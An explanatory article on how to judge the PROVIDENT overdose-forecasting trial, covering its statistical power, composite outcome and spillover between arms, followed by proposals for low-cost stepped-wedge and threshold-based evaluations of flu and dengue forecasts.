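*Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) reports that each organization could earn up to $10,000 a year for attending training, and that staff also received iPads. The researchers asked them to log in only once every six months. Even so, one of the original four organizations left because it had moved staff to other services. In focus groups early in the trial, 15 workers from the remaining three described staff shortages, burnout and the trauma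 of losing clients. A health department that can't pay people to use a forecast should probably expect less use than in this trial.

The same three organizations worked in both arms, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If workers learned from the map what a high-risk neighbourhood looks like, they might have used that knowledge in comparison towns too, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. If they spent less time in comparison towns to spend more in highlighted neighbourhoods, the trial could overestimate it. For example, if this shift prevented five overdoses in one arm and caused five in the other, the arms would differ by ten overdoses even though the statewide total had not changed.

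### The trial's results and what it could detect

The trial ran from 15 November 2021 to 15 August 2024. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the investigators posted results under registry number NCT05096429 on 9 April 2026. Brandon Marshall, who led the trial, discussed the findings two weeks later in a webinar, NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). Neither Syfrah's copy nor the webinar announcement includes the overdose rates in the two arms, so they don't show whether the predictions helped. The team planned to offer the tool to other states if it proved effective, according to The PROVIDENT Study's website.

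The main outcome was the combined rate of fatal and non-fatal overdoses. In the protocol *Preventing Overdose using Information and Data from the Environment (PROVIDENT)*, Marshall, Alexander-Scott and colleagues (2022) planned to count non-fatal overdoses using emergency department visits. The final registry entry uses ambulance calls for suspected opioid overdoses instead.

Counting fatal and nonfatal overdoses together gives the trial more events to compare, but it can hide lives saved. Suppose 100 people in a town overdose, ten would die without naloxone, and naloxone saves three of those ten. Deaths fall by 30%, but the town still records 100 overdoses if an ambulance attends all the survivors. If friends revive people without calling an ambulance, the recorded total falls even though just as many people overdosed. Readers should therefore look at deaths separately.

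A trial of this size could easily miss a useful reduction in deaths. If deaths continued at about 370 a year and were spread between the arms in proportion to their 499 and 310 neighbourhoods, the intervention arm would have had about 630 deaths during the trial and the comparison arm about 390. Chance alone could then produce a difference in death rates of about 12% in either direction. Differences between cities unrelated to the trial would increase the uncertainty.

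Even a large increase in services might not produce a 12% fall. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies to Expand Community-Based Distribution of Naloxone in Rhode Island* simulated the effect of handing out 10,000 more naloxone kits. It projected 45 to 73 fewer deaths over three years out of an expected 756, a reduction of 6% to 10%, depending on how people got the kits. Predictions that only change where existing kits go would probably achieve less.

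The HEALing Communities Study, a larger trial in 67 communities in four states, had the same difficulty. It helped communities expand naloxone distribution, addiction treatment and safer prescribing, but didn't test forecasts. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* reports 47.2 opioid deaths per 100,000 people in the intervention communities and 51.7 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 24% fewer deaths to 9% more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 40% reduction, according to *Impact of the Communities That HEAL Intervention on Buprenorphine-Waivered Practitioners*.

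*The effectiveness of the Communities That HEAL intervention* reports that the same communities had 15% fewer hospital and emergency visits for non-fatal opioid overdoses, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. NIDA's headline overstates the deaths result, because the trial could not rule out a worthwhile reduction in deaths. An inconclusive result from PROVIDENT would need the same caution.

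### What carries over to infectious disease

PROVIDENT's practical lessons apply to flu as well as overdoses. Before anyone builds a model, a health department can agree on an accuracy target based on how many places its staff can reach. It can also compare the model with a list based on past cases, and it should expect interest in a dashboard to fade.

The size of any benefit from PROVIDENT's overdose predictions can't be used to estimate the benefit of epidemic forecasts, because overdose risk changes more slowly. A neighbourhood with many overdoses this year often has many next year, so a six-month prediction can be useful, whereas a three-week-old flu forecast is nearly worthless. Flu forecasts also have to get the timing right, while PROVIDENT only had to rank neighbourhoods.

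Infections also spread between the two arms of a trial. If a forecast leads one county to vaccinate more people, fewer of them infect residents of a neighboring comparison county, so the trial underestimates the forecast's effect. Preventing an infection early can prevent many later ones, which makes an effective response more valuable but also makes the original forecast look less accurate.

A flu trial, however, has more events to count, because hospital admissions for flu far outnumber a small state's overdose deaths. But if flu peaks in every county in the same two weeks, a winter with thousands of admissions still gives the trial only one epidemic to study.

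### Using warning thresholds as a natural experiment

Dengue researchers often judge warning systems by how early and how reliably they detect outbreaks. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* applied a warning method to clinic visits in Brazil's 5,570 municipalities. The method warned of 48.5% of outbreaks with at least 100 cases per 100,000 people, and 68.4% of those with at least 300, before existing surveillance detected them. The study did not measure whether earlier warnings reduced infections.

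A country with that many municipalities could test this without a randomized trial by setting a fixed threshold for action. Suppose health workers visit homes wherever the forecast chance of an outbreak is at least 50%. Towns at 48% and 52% have nearly the same risk, but only those at 52% get visits. If dengue is then clearly less common just above the threshold than just below it, the visits probably helped. This works only if officials follow the threshold, and it measures the benefit only for towns near it. It also needs many such towns, so it would suit Brazil's municipalities better than Vietnam's provinces, which mergers in 2025 reduced from 63 to 34. In Vietnam, the trial of E-Dengue planned for 2026 to 2028 should give more direct evidence.

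### A test a health department could afford

NIH's *Reducing Drug-Related Mortality Using Predictive Analytics* (2022) lists $632,314 for PROVIDENT in that year alone. A health department could spend far less by testing an existing flu forecast and introducing it in stages.

Suppose 12 counties want the forecast. The department divides them into three groups of four and draws lots to decide which group starts first.

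| | Winter 1 | Winter 2 | Winter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast |
| Group B | Usual data | Forecast | Forecast |
| Group C | Usual data | Usual data | Forecast |

Every county eventually gets the forecast, which makes it easier to persuade them all to take part. The department should compare counties with and without the forecast in the same winter, because a mild season could otherwise make the forecast look effective. By the third winter every county has the forecast, so the main measurements can stop after the second. Counties that share a hospital should be in the same group, or the hospital's managers will have the forecast for some of their patients and not others.

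With so few counties, a simple draw could put all the big cities in one group. There are 34,650 ways to divide 12 counties into these three groups. The department can discard those badly unbalanced in population or past flu and draw one of the rest. *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests* describes a similar method that the HEALing researchers used. To analyse the results, the department can calculate the difference between counties with and without the forecast under every division it kept. If only 2% of those divisions give a difference as large as the one actually used, chance is an unlikely explanation.

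Twelve counties will rarely be enough to show an effect on deaths, but a log of decisions can show much sooner whether the forecast changes what hospital managers do. Each week, the manager writes down whether to open an overflow ward, then looks at the forecast and records a final decision. Managers without the forecast should also decide twice, looking again at the usual data in between, because people sometimes change their minds just from thinking again.

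Suppose managers who receive the forecast record 240 pairs of decisions and change their minds in 30. In 18 of those cases they switch to opening a ward, and a surge follows in 8. In the other 12 they switch to not opening one, and a surge follows in 2. As in the earlier examples, opening a ward costs 1 and an unprepared surge costs 4.

| Change after seeing the forecast | Cases | Surges | Effect on ward costs | Effect on surge losses | Net gain |
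|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ward | 18 | 8 | 18 more | 32 less | 14 |
| Don't open a ward | 12 | 2 | 12 less | 8 more | 4 |

The changes saved 18 units in total, worth $90,000 if opening a ward costs $5,000. The department has to subtract the cost of the forecast, including the modellers' work, training and the time managers spend reading it. It should also subtract any gain that managers without the forecast achieved by reconsidering.

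The calculation assumes that an open ward prevents the loss from a surge. The department can check this by comparing cancelled operations and waiting times between counties that can see the forecasts and those that can't yet. It should choose these measures before the first winter. It should also keep making forecasts for the counties that can't see them, so that it can count how often following the forecasts would have led to a different action from the one managers took.
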